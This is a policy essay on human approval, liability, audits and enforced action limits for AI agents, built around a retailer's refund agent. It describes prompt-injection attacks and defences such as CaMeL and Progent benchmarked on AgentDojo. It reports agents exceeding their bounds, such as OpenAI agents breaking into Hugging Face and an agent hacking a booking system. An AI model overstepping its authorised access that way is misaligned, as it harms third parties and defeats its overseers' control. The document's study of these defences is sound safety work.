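| Observe | Approves nothing, but may watch or audit the results | Reads a sample of closures the next morning |

Observing covers both watching live, when someone may still be able to stop an action, and reviewing it afterwards.

Feng and colleagues treat how involved the user is as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish a user who acts as a consultant from one who acts as an approver. An agent writing a report would ask a consultant what the report should contain. With an approver, it would choose a format itself and ask for confirmation, so the approver could refuse but would be responding to a choice the agent had framed.

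The degree of human approval can vary from one action to the next, as with Subbarayalu's five levels. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, and it can ask again if a command resembles one the user has approved but looks riskier. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring the approver to write a justification. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action.

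### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking;
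- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone can intervene, but it does not require anyone to approve a decision. The Platform Work Directive is stricter in this respect, because it requires a person to decide account suspensions. Article 14 requires approval only for remote biometric identification, where an organisation may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

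The duty concerning automation bias is also hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes in a system's design and the context of its use. A provider can use a manual to warn overseers about automation bias, but cannot stop an employer from giving them only 30 seconds per case.

These requirements, like the Act's logging duties, do not apply yet and would not cover the retailer's refund agent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

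### Approval that tests understanding

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes a more demanding kind of approval in a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He expects AI systems eventually to outperform people at almost every job, and AI-run companies to operate much faster than human-run ones. Organisations would then have strong incentives to hand decisions to AI systems, even if the systems did what their developers intended. Under the "leash" Schulman proposes, an AI system would need approval before any consequential action from a person who understood the action's rationale, drawbacks and benefits. The system might have to teach the person the background and then quiz them on it.

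For account 4417, the quiz might ask which facts justify the closure, what the customer would lose and what evidence would change the decision. An employee who could not answer could not approve the closure. But if the AI system writes both the lesson and the quiz, a correct answer shows only that she understood the lesson. She could answer every question about the missing parcels without learning that the scanner had failed. The retailer should therefore write the questions itself and give her the courier's records directly.

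Schulman gives two examples of consequential actions: a transaction of sufficiently high value and an action that significantly affects someone, such as firing them. He does not settle which other actions qualify, and any threshold will be partly arbitrary. A $90 refund is trivial to the retailer but may matter a lot to the customer.

People also disagree about when an agent should ask. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse in each of 156 scenarios. All three agreed on 79. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

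Schulman wants the AI system itself to enforce the leash, but Pochampally's results suggest this is risky. All ten models in the study stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tools were simulated and the scenarios short, so the rates may differ in real use. Three of the models were also tested with explicit rules and followed them almost perfectly. A delegator should therefore list the actions that need approval and have a policy engine block them until approval arrives, though the AI model can still prepare the explanation.

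Schulman, who calls the idea preliminary, expects pressure to remove the leash because it would slow things down. He worries more that regulators would be pressured to bar AI systems from work they should be allowed to do. He compares this to New York's subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Basing approval requirements on the harm an action could do, rather than on whose job it used to be, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

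### Responsibility and irreversible acts

One reason to reserve decisions for people is that an AI system cannot bear moral responsibility for them. Mitchell and colleagues note that philosophers usually explain action through beliefs, desires and reasons, and that AI systems are not known to have such mental states. In *The Interposition Problem*, Valente (2026) worries more that people will lose authorship of their own decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to "handle my inbox", and it sends a reply committing her to a financial arrangement. She authorised the agent but did not make that decision, although others will treat it as hers.

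Responsibility alone does not require a person to make every decision. Employers answer for decisions they leave to their staff, and a delegator can answer for an agent's decisions in the same way. The case for keeping a decision with a person is stronger when part of its value comes from a person having made it. An apology that an agent sends without the knowledge of the person it speaks for is not really an apology, and a defendant may reasonably want a judge to have considered the sentence.

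A more practical reason for human approval is that some actions cannot be reversed. A successful complaint can reopen an account but cannot undo surgery, so approval beforehand may be the last chance to catch a mistake. Yet many trivial acts, such as sending an email, are also irreversible. Valente therefore proposes a "non-delegable core" of actions that are both irreversible and closely tied to who a person is, such as ending an important relationship or making an irreversible medical decision. Agents could not take these actions on their own even if the user consented.

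Valente's list is too broad in places. It includes binding contracts, which would cover buying a train ticket. People also give human agents power of attorney to sell their homes, so anyone defending a ban that overrides consent needs to explain why AI agents should be treated differently. An approval requirement that users can waive for routine purchases would be easier to defend.

### Approval by Congress

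Delegating government decisions to AI also raises the question of who has the democratic authority to do so. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a US president because they have their own values, must obey the law and can face prosecution. Developers could build an AI system to obey without any of these restraints, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. Its design could then matter as much as the choice of a department head, whom the Senate must confirm.

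O'Keefe proposes that Congress list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The law would prohibit AI in these areas by default, with exceptions for testing and probably for narrow AI systems. To deploy any other AI system in these areas, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the system, its safeguards, its test results, and who could use it and for what. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill authorising that deployment. The bill could set an expiry date and specify which later changes needed a new vote. Officials who wilfully broke the prohibition would face civil and criminal penalties.

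Congress would be approving a system rather than each decision it makes. O'Keefe's example shows why approval can work better at that level. A system that combined records from many agencies, obtained warrants and recommended prosecutions might uncover thousands of real crimes, but a malicious government could aim it only at political opponents. An official reviewing one case at a time might find good evidence in each and never notice that only opponents were being targeted.

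A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand takes a similar approach to the military. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the defense secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress before using fully autonomous weapons. Other "high-consequence" uses, such as lethal targeting, would need approval from senior defense officials, who would have to notify Congress. A separate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", so the secretary could use the waiver without Congress first voting to allow it, unlike under Gillibrand's bill.

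One objection is that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical expertise. O'Keefe accepts both concerns as reasonable and proposes a new research office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. He also notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. The office would help with expertise but do little about gridlock, so useful systems could wait years for a vote. The case for requiring a vote is therefore most convincing for a short list of uses where abuse would be hard to undo.

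### The argument against building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They rank AI systems by how much of a program's operation the model controls. At the lower levels, the model chooses between paths a developer has written or decides which tool to use. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints".

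Below the top level of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent at the top level can write any code, so it might get around the block in a way nobody foresaw, or override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with each level, and they find no clear benefit from the top one. They based their conclusion on a review of research, marketing, surveys and news coverage, and considered 14 values in turn. They did not measure how much harm occurs at each level, so the conclusion is a reasoned prediction.

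Coding agents such as CodeBuddy already write and run code, but within limits set by their users and developers. Under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, these agents are not fully autonomous as long as those limits hold, so in practice their proposal largely amounts to requiring limits that an agent cannot rewrite. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) instead defines full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, an agent is fully autonomous if its user can only watch it or press an emergency off-switch, so a refund agent with a strict spending cap could qualify. Lawmakers who wanted to ban "fully autonomous AI" would have to choose between these definitions.

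Supporters of full autonomy argue that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system if anyone builds it.

### What approval costs and what it can hide

Requiring approval can harm the people it is meant to protect. At two minutes per claim, approving all of the retailer's 2,000 daily claims would take about 67 hours of work a day, and customers with valid claims would wait for their money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends requiring approval at defined points according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable. But a good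 record on routine cases is weak evidence about unusual ones. The refund agent could handle 10,000 ordinary claims correctly and still misjudge the first case involving a broken scanner.

Feng and colleagues point out that involving users may also introduce errors that the agent would have avoided, if the information is too complex for them to follow. Where tests show that this happens, defenders of human approval have to argue that a human decision is worth some loss of accuracy. That argument is plausible for criminal sentencing but much less so for reading X-rays.

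A more fundamental objection is that a person may approve a decision that the system has in effect already made. Santoro (2026) calls this the "oversight fallacy" in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*. Officials review a system's outputs after its designers have made the important choices about what it should optimise and which data it should use. In Santoro's hypothetical city, an AI system sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra patrols record more incidents, so the system sends still more police. No single decision looks clearly wrong to the officials overseeing it.

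Valente describes a related problem, "agency laundering", in which the wording or timing of a request makes it impractical for the user to refuse. The record then shows that the user approved, although the agent effectively decided. Valente suggests looking for many almost instant approvals and for approval rates that barely differ between kinds of serious action. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. These figures need interpretation, because a low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is usually right.

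Defenders of human approval can accept much of this criticism and move some approvals to an earlier stage. Santoro himself wants legislators and officials to set limits in advance on what a system may optimise, what data it may use and when it may act alone, and would still require human review in some high-stakes cases. O'Keefe's proposal would have Congress examine a system's design before anyone used it. At the retailer, staff would approve individual closures, but a manager would also have to approve the rule that missing warehouse scans justify closing an account. The manager could first ask how often the scanners fail.

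## The case for liability and outside audit

A manager has little reason to check how often the scanners fail if customers bear the losses. Supporters of liability would make the retailer pay for wrongful closures and let it find the cheapest way to avoid them. Supporters of outside audit would have an independent expert inspect the system, ideally before it harms anyone, and would penalise a firm that failed the inspection. Both groups would let the firm choose its own approvals, caps and records because they assume it knows its systems better than a legislator does.

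The case for liability also extends to the companies that build the agents. A Lawfare article points out that developers choose the training data, the model's design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through their prices. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, opposes making developers liable for what their customers do. But in *How Should AI Liability Work?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he accepts that people who expect liability to start a "race to the top" in safety have a point.

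### Fault and foreseeability

Most claims for accidental harm in the United States and Canada allege negligence. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her loss. American judges sometimes decide what was reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

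where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose failed scanners lead the retailer's agent to close 400 accounts wrongly in a year, at an average cost to the customer of $60. The expected loss is $24,000. If checking each scanner before a closure would cost $5,000 a year and prevent all 400 mistakes, a retailer that skips the check is negligent.

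The formula needs a value for P, which may be unknown for a new agent. Courts also look at what other careful firms do, but firms haven't used AI agents long enough to have settled practices.

A defendant is normally liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents because their developers and users cannot fully anticipate what they will do, as Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents*. The result depends largely on how specifically a court describes the harm. Even if hardly anyone would have predicted that a particular scanner would fail for two days and that the agent would treat the missing parcels as fraud, anyone could have predicted that an agent closing accounts based on warehouse data would sometimes be wrong. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025)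 fears that courts will choose the broader description. He argues that because people use intelligence for everything, it is hard to name a misuse that the maker of a general-purpose AI system could not have foreseen.

A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026 may test the point. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegation.

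### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable for their agents or liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable precautions. If the retailer checks its scanners and still wrongly closes 20 accounts, the customers bear the loss under a negligence rule, while the retailer bears it under strict liability. Strict liability also spares judges from deciding how much testing an AI agent needs, and it gives the retailer a reason to consider whether to automate closures at all.

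American courts have applied strict liability to defective products since the 1960s. The claimant still has to show a defect, and it is unclear what counts as one in an AI system. A fraud model that is right 98% of the time may be the best anyone can build, yet it will still flag some honest customers. It makes little sense to call the model defective each time it does.

Strict liability can also drive useful services off the market. Ball writes that by the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had left American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggling to afford insurance or unable to get it.

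The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes holding whoever runs a model responsible for its actions under both criminal and civil law, so that a firm could not escape liability by using someone else's open model. This rule is simple to apply when a company runs the model on its own hardware, but less so when a retailer rents an agent from a vendor that rents its computers from a cloud provider. The proposal would also make individuals liable for models they run at home, though they may be unable to pay for serious harm.

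### An employer's liability for its agents

Employers are already liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was careful. Extending this rule to AI agents seems natural but is difficult, because the employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. A court would have to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been negligent in a human employee, which is an odd question because software makes different mistakes from people.

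The limits of an AI agent's job are also harder to define. Axios reports that a user in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. An employer can be liable for an employee who uses a forbidden method to do an assigned task, so by analogy the user would owe the other person compensation. But an employer selects, trains and supervises its staff, whereas the user had only typed a request. The company that built the agent was in a much better position to prevent the hack.

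Under agency law, an agent can bind a principal to a deal through apparent authority, meaning the authority that the principal's own conduct leads outsiders to believe the agent has. In its guide *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects disputes about consumers' agents to depend on apparent authority and on what the consumer actually delegated. If the retailer's agent promised a customer a $300 refund, the $100 cap would block the payment, but the customer could still argue that the retailer had put the agent there to make such promises.

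### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its AI system, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), avoids most of these problems. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada then refused the refund, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute as a small claim.

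Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). "A separate legal entity" is the tribunal's description of an argument that the airline never explained, though later accounts often attribute the phrase to the airline. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible.

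The ruling was based on fault. Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss, according to passages reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2024). The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and awarded C$650.88 in damages, as CTV News reported in *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.

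A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and this one gives little guidance on what reasonable care for a chatbot involves. The case was also unusually easy. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, observe that it had one clear harm, one identifiable victim, a simple chain of causes and a tribunal able to hear it, and that these conditions rarely occur together. Moffatt could read the chatbot's mistake on a screen, but the retailer's customer cannot see the scan records that led to her closure.

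### Laws against blaming the AI

California has put the main point of Moffatt into a statute. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, describes it as a simple but powerful guardrail in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

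The prohibition is simple, but it leaves most defences available, and the law firm Baker Botts fairly calls it "narrow but targeted". The same section allows a defendant to present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The retailer could not say "the agent did it", but it could argue that nobody would have expected the scanner to fail or that the warehouse contractor was to blame.

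An Australian parliamentary committee reached a similar position in the final report it tabled on November 24, 2026. In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026) paraphrases Recommendation 22 as saying that where AI agents do tasks for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the law must be able to hold those people or companies accountable. The report makes more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, and the government would have to turn this one into rules. As Neely words it, the recommendation makes a human or a company answerable but does not specify how to divide liability between a developer, a vendor and a retailer.

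Contracts often divide liability before any court does. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have less money and less ability to spot risks. Srinivasan (2026) also criticises laws such as California's for assuming a simple chain of developer, deployer and user. She wants lawmakers to require the infrastructure for tracing agents' actions before courts have to improvise.

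### Evidence under the EU's new product liability rules

A claimant usually has to prove her case with documents that the defendant holds. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is meant to correct this. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

The Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it is defective. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court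 must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The Directive does not require manufacturers to keep good records, but it gives them a reason to, because a manufacturer that never kept logs cannot disclose them or use them to rebut a presumption.

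The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not help the retailer's customer, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, and she lost a discount and a delivery. The retailer is also not the agent's manufacturer if it bought the agent from a vendor. She would need to rely on contract law or national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some fault claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

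### Internal audit, third-party audit and certification

An auditor can look for the failing scanner before anyone is hurt, whereas liability applies only afterward. In an internal audit, the firm's own staff inspect the system, preferably staff from outside the team that built it. They can see almost everything, but they report to the employer whose conduct they are judging. In a third-party audit, an outside expert inspects the system and reports the findings. Certification goes further, because an outside body declares that the system or firm meets a published standard and can later withdraw the certificate. In Bovens's terms, a confidential report that the firm may ignore is closer to advice than to accountability.

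Who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants normally hired their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their emissions. The temptation to please a client may be greater for auditors of AI systems, because an AI agent's behaviour is harder to check than a smokestack reading.

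### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was among the first places to require outside audits of algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tools.

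The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have traditionally treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

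For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer has no such tool or has ignored the law.

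Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department relied on complaints and had received only two about these tools. Candidates who do not know that software rejected them will not complain about a missing audit. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law did make 18 reports public, but an audit requirement can be easy to ignore when firms decide whether it applies to them and the regulator waits for complaints.

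### Trading certification for protection

Ball proposes to encourage AI developers to undergo audits by offering them legal protection. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it once a year and certify it if it met the standards. People harmed when a customer misused a certified developer's model could not sue the developer over that misuse.

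The protection would end if the developer behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. It would not cover harm that the developer itself caused. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a secure test and starts defrauding people, and he thinks the developer should probably be liable for that. The attack on Hugging Face closely resembles this example, so such a certificate would probably not shield OpenAI from California's claims.

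Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, which lawmakers regulate directly. He also doubts that victims would sue the right company. For example, Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. An American victim would find Anthropic the easiest to sue, whatever its share of the blame. Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of what defendants pay, compared with 85% under a US scheme for vaccine injuries.

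Developers might all join the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid lax bodies. But if one body had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those firms to lawsuits because of a single firm's failure, so the commission might look for excuses not to do it.

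The vaccine comparison also partly undercuts the proposal, because the vaccine scheme limits lawsuits but pays the injured from a fund. Under Ball's trade, a person cheated by a fraudster who used a certified model would have to pursue the fraudster, who may be impossible to find. The argument for the trade is therefore strongest if certification prevents a lot of harm, which nobody has yet tested.

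The plan concerns developers, so the retailer would still be exposed to liability. Ball thinks ordinary liability works reasonably well for harm that businesses cause by using AI, so he would probably agree with the supporters of liability about account 4417.

### The White House deadline

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The dates implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

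In October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system in June, and the breach was not disclosed until September. Britain also has no general requirement for independent safety checks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's rules, along with liability and redress.

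### What deterrence needs

Liability changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm expects to pay. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the firm and collect the money. The legal economist Steven Shavell made this argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and found the case for regulation stronger when firms could avoid being sued or could not afford to pay for the harm.

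In the example of the 400 wrongful closures, the retailer may have little incentive to check its scanners. Suppose half the customers realise that the retailer made a mistake, and 40% of those, or 80 people, can prove it. If one in ten of them thinks $60 is worth a claim and wins, the retailer pays eight people a total of $480 for $24,000 of harm. It will not spend $5,000 on checking scanners to save $480. Damages would have to exceed $625 per successful claim before the check paid for itself, and reach $3,000, or 50 times the loss, before the retailer faced the full cost of its mistakes. Class actions, fixed statutory damages and suits by public authorities can all narrow this gap, but each works only if someone discovers that the closures share a cause.

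At the other extreme, a harm can exceed the firm's assets. A start-up with $2 million in assets would lose no more from a $2 billion accident than from a $2 million one. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk.

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since an internal report can become evidence that they knew about them. Society depends heavily on those developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or credibly neutral outside experts must check developers' work in advance.

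A firm can also fail to protect itself even when it has strong reasons to. Knight Capital had left its own limit unconnected, and its software fault cost it about 38 times as much as the penalty it later paid. A damages award could not have given it a much stronger motive. Making firms pay gives them a reason to look for suitable controls, but does not ensure that they find them or install them properly.

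### How liability, limits and records support each other

Action limits can make up for part of this weakness, because they restrict harm in advance, whether or not anyone would sue. They also make risks easier to insure. At $60 a closure, a fault that closed 2,000 accounts in a day would cost customers $120,000, but the limit of 20 closures a day would cap that day's loss at $1,200. An insurer could base a premium on the lower figure and might make the limit a condition of cover.

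Records help a court decide who is responsible. From the grants that connect Maria Ortiz to the accounts agent, it could see whether the retailer authorised a closure, an agent exceeded its instructions or a vendor's software failed. Neely adds that an agent's own explanation, however confident, is very weak evidence in a dispute.

Firms have more reason to adopt some of these controls than others. The retailer doesn't need a law to make it cap refunds, because it loses its own money when the agent overpays. Wrongful closures mostly harm the customer, so the retailer has much less reason to limit closures or to record the evidence behind them. Liability could give it a stronger reason to do both.

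Whether liability encourages a retailer to keep records depends on which side loses when evidence is missing. If the customer has to prove everything, a retailer with thin records is safer than one with full records. In the Moffatt case, missing evidence counted against the company. Air Canada said its terms protected it, but the tribunal rejected that defence because the airline never provided the relevant part of the contract. If a court treated missing agent logs the same way, the retailer would have a good reason to keep them.

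## Do action limits hold in practice?

Supporters of action limits argue that a rule enforced outside the AI model holds whatever the model does. McCann expects a single checkpoint to enforce its policy with mathematical certainty. Critics reply that the most harmful actions are the ones nobody foresaw when writing the rules. McCann partly agrees, because agents combine tools in sequences that nobody anticipated. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

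The two sides are partly talking about different failures. An agent may defeat the software that enforces a limit, or act through a route the limit does not cover. A permitted action can also cause harm even when the limit works perfectly.

### Tests on AgentDojo

Most tests of enforced limits use prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page that an agent will read. The standard benchmark, AgentDojo, gives an agent 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the data its tools return. It scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. In the original study, *AgentDojo* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks without an attack, and 47.7% of the attacks on it succeeded.

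CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, divides the agent's work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The other reads emails and web pages but cannot use tools, so a hidden instruction never reaches the model that plans. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks written policies before each tool call. For example, a policy could block a payment if the recipient came from an email. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes these policies as constraints on the agent's observable actions, so they do not rely solely on the model to resist an attack.

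Progent checks each of an ordinary agent's tool calls against rules about the tool and its inputs. An AI model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If the user wants a summary posted to their own Slack account, the rules might permit messages only to that account. A program called a solver checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules apply at once, and the rest need approval. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, reported that successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of completed tasks, even though their main test approved every change automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed such a review.

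*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. A later test found a much larger loss of performance. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran adapted versions of both defences on 629 attacks and compared them with their own system, in which a separate program carries out an action only if the action exactly matches the request that the policy engine approved.

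| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 47.2% | 31.5% |
| Progent | 60.8% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| CaMeL | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0% |
| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 56.6% | 0.6% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. An agent that did nothing would also stop every attack, so the share of attacks stopped means little without the share of tasks completed. Ma and Schmid have an interest in their own system, and their adaptations may have put the others at a disadvantage. Progent's results depend on who writes its rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observed no successful attacks on Progent when the rules were hand-written.

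Written policies matter for CaMeL too. Separating the two models stops a hidden instruction from adding a step to the plan, but an attacker can still supply false data for a planned step, such as an account number on an invoice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without its policy checks, and in one category 138 of 141 attacks on one model succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

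### Attackers who adapt, and newer models

AgentDojo's attacks use fixed wording, so a defence can score well by recognising the words. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite each attack over six rounds, guided only by how well earlier versions had worked. In tests on agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the rewriting raised the attacks' success rate from 0% to 28% against a filter that looks for suspicious text. The rate stayed at about 8% against Progent and at or near zero against CaMeL. This is good evidence for the supporters' central argument, since a rule that forbids a payment works however persuasively the attacker asks for it.

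Enforced limits reduced the agent's usefulness much more when the user left more to the agent, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Progent reduced the share of open-ended coding, shopping and everyday tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%. Ma and colleagues explain that for many such requests, Progent derives rules that only let the agent read. ROPE, a defence developed by some of the same researchers, permits a sensitive value such as a payee only if it can be traced to the user. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3% of the open-ended tasks, and 2.9% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The large loss of usefulness therefore comes partly from how designers set the limits.

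Some newer models resist nearly all of the benchmark's attacks without added protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models, making 949 attacks on unprotected teams of agents running each one. None succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In a smaller test, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that two current models resisted every attack unaided. For those models, a strict form of default deny added no protection and cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

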